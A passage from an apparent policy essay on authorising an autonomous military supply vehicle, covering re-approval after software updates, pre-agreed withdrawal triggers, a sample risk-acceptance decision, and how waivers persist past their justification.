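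**Re-approval after change** keeps the evidence tied to the version that soldiers are using, but it clashes with frequent updates. A vehicle that receives new driving software every month never has more than a month of service on its current version. If it runs for 500 hours that month without a failure, the upper bound is still 6 failures per 1,000 hours, or 3 casualties in the next month, which is worse than the convoys. Adding vehicles does not help, because ten vehicles would collect ten times the evidence but also create ten times the exposure. The army can keep the old version until the new one has been through realistic simulation, or rest its safety claim on a limiter whose software never changes. A strict rule can also delay the repair of a dangerous fault, so the approval should allow an emergency return to an earlier version.

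**Withdrawal triggers** are conditions, agreed in advance, that will end the deployment. The army might agree to withdraw the vehicle after a third strike in its first 1,000 hours. If the vehicle is as dangerous as the convoys, with 4 strikes per 1,000 hours, this trigger would catch it about 76% of the time. If its true rate is 1 per 1,000, the army would wrongly withdraw it about 8% of the time. With a trigger at the second strike, those figures would rise to 91% and 26%. People could avoid either trigger by reclassifying a strike as the pedestrian's fault, so the written trigger should count every contact, whoever caused it.

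### Accepting a risk and finding a system safe

The official's decision about the supply vehicle could read like this:

> I authorise one vehicle, build standard 3 with software release 1.4, to supply the outpost by the eastern road until 31 March 2027, for at most 500 hours a month. Nobody has shown that it meets the claimed rate of less than one strike in 10,000 hours. On present evidence it may injure up to 1.5 people a month. I accept this risk because crewed convoys on the road suffer two casualties a month. I will withdraw this authorisation after a third strike in the vehicle's first 1,000 hours, or if enemy attacks on the road fall by more than a quarter.

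The last condition refers to attacks because nobody will be able to count convoy casualties once the convoys stop.

The official decided to accept the vehicle's risk on one road in one winter, which does not make the vehicle any safer. A finding of safety would be a claim about the vehicle itself. An assessor could make it, new evidence could refute it, and another base with the same conditions could rely on it. A base with no convoy casualties could not rely on the official's decision, because it would not have the same reason to accept the risk. Someone there might see only that headquarters approved the vehicle for operations and mistake the approval for evidence that it is safe.

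A named person should sign the decision, because somebody must be able to explain it and change it. When a committee accepts a risk, each member can believe that another one checked the figures. The US Department of Homeland Security lets its chief AI officer waive its AI rules, even its prohibitions, but requires the officer to document the technical and operational reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Hegseth's strategy requires neither reasons nor an end date when the Barrier Removal Board waives a test, although it requires officials who refuse a data request from his department's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days.

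Waivers of this kind tend to last longer than the reasons for them. The Chinook Mk 2 flew on its interim release for almost five years. The supply vehicle's waiver might also stay in place without anyone deciding that it should. The official who signed it could move to another post after a few months, and the developer, having sold its vehicles, would have little reason to pay for the remaining tests. Months without an accident would then start to look like proof of safety, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" has a similar effect, since nobody can say when it stops applying.

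An official can make routine renewal harder on the day of signing. Each renewal should require a signature from someone who did not sign the original permission, and a new calculation based on the hours driven since the last change and the current danger on the road. Under the contract, part of the developer's payment can be held back until the missing evidence arrives. The army should also keep a few convoy crews trained so that it can still let the permission lapse.
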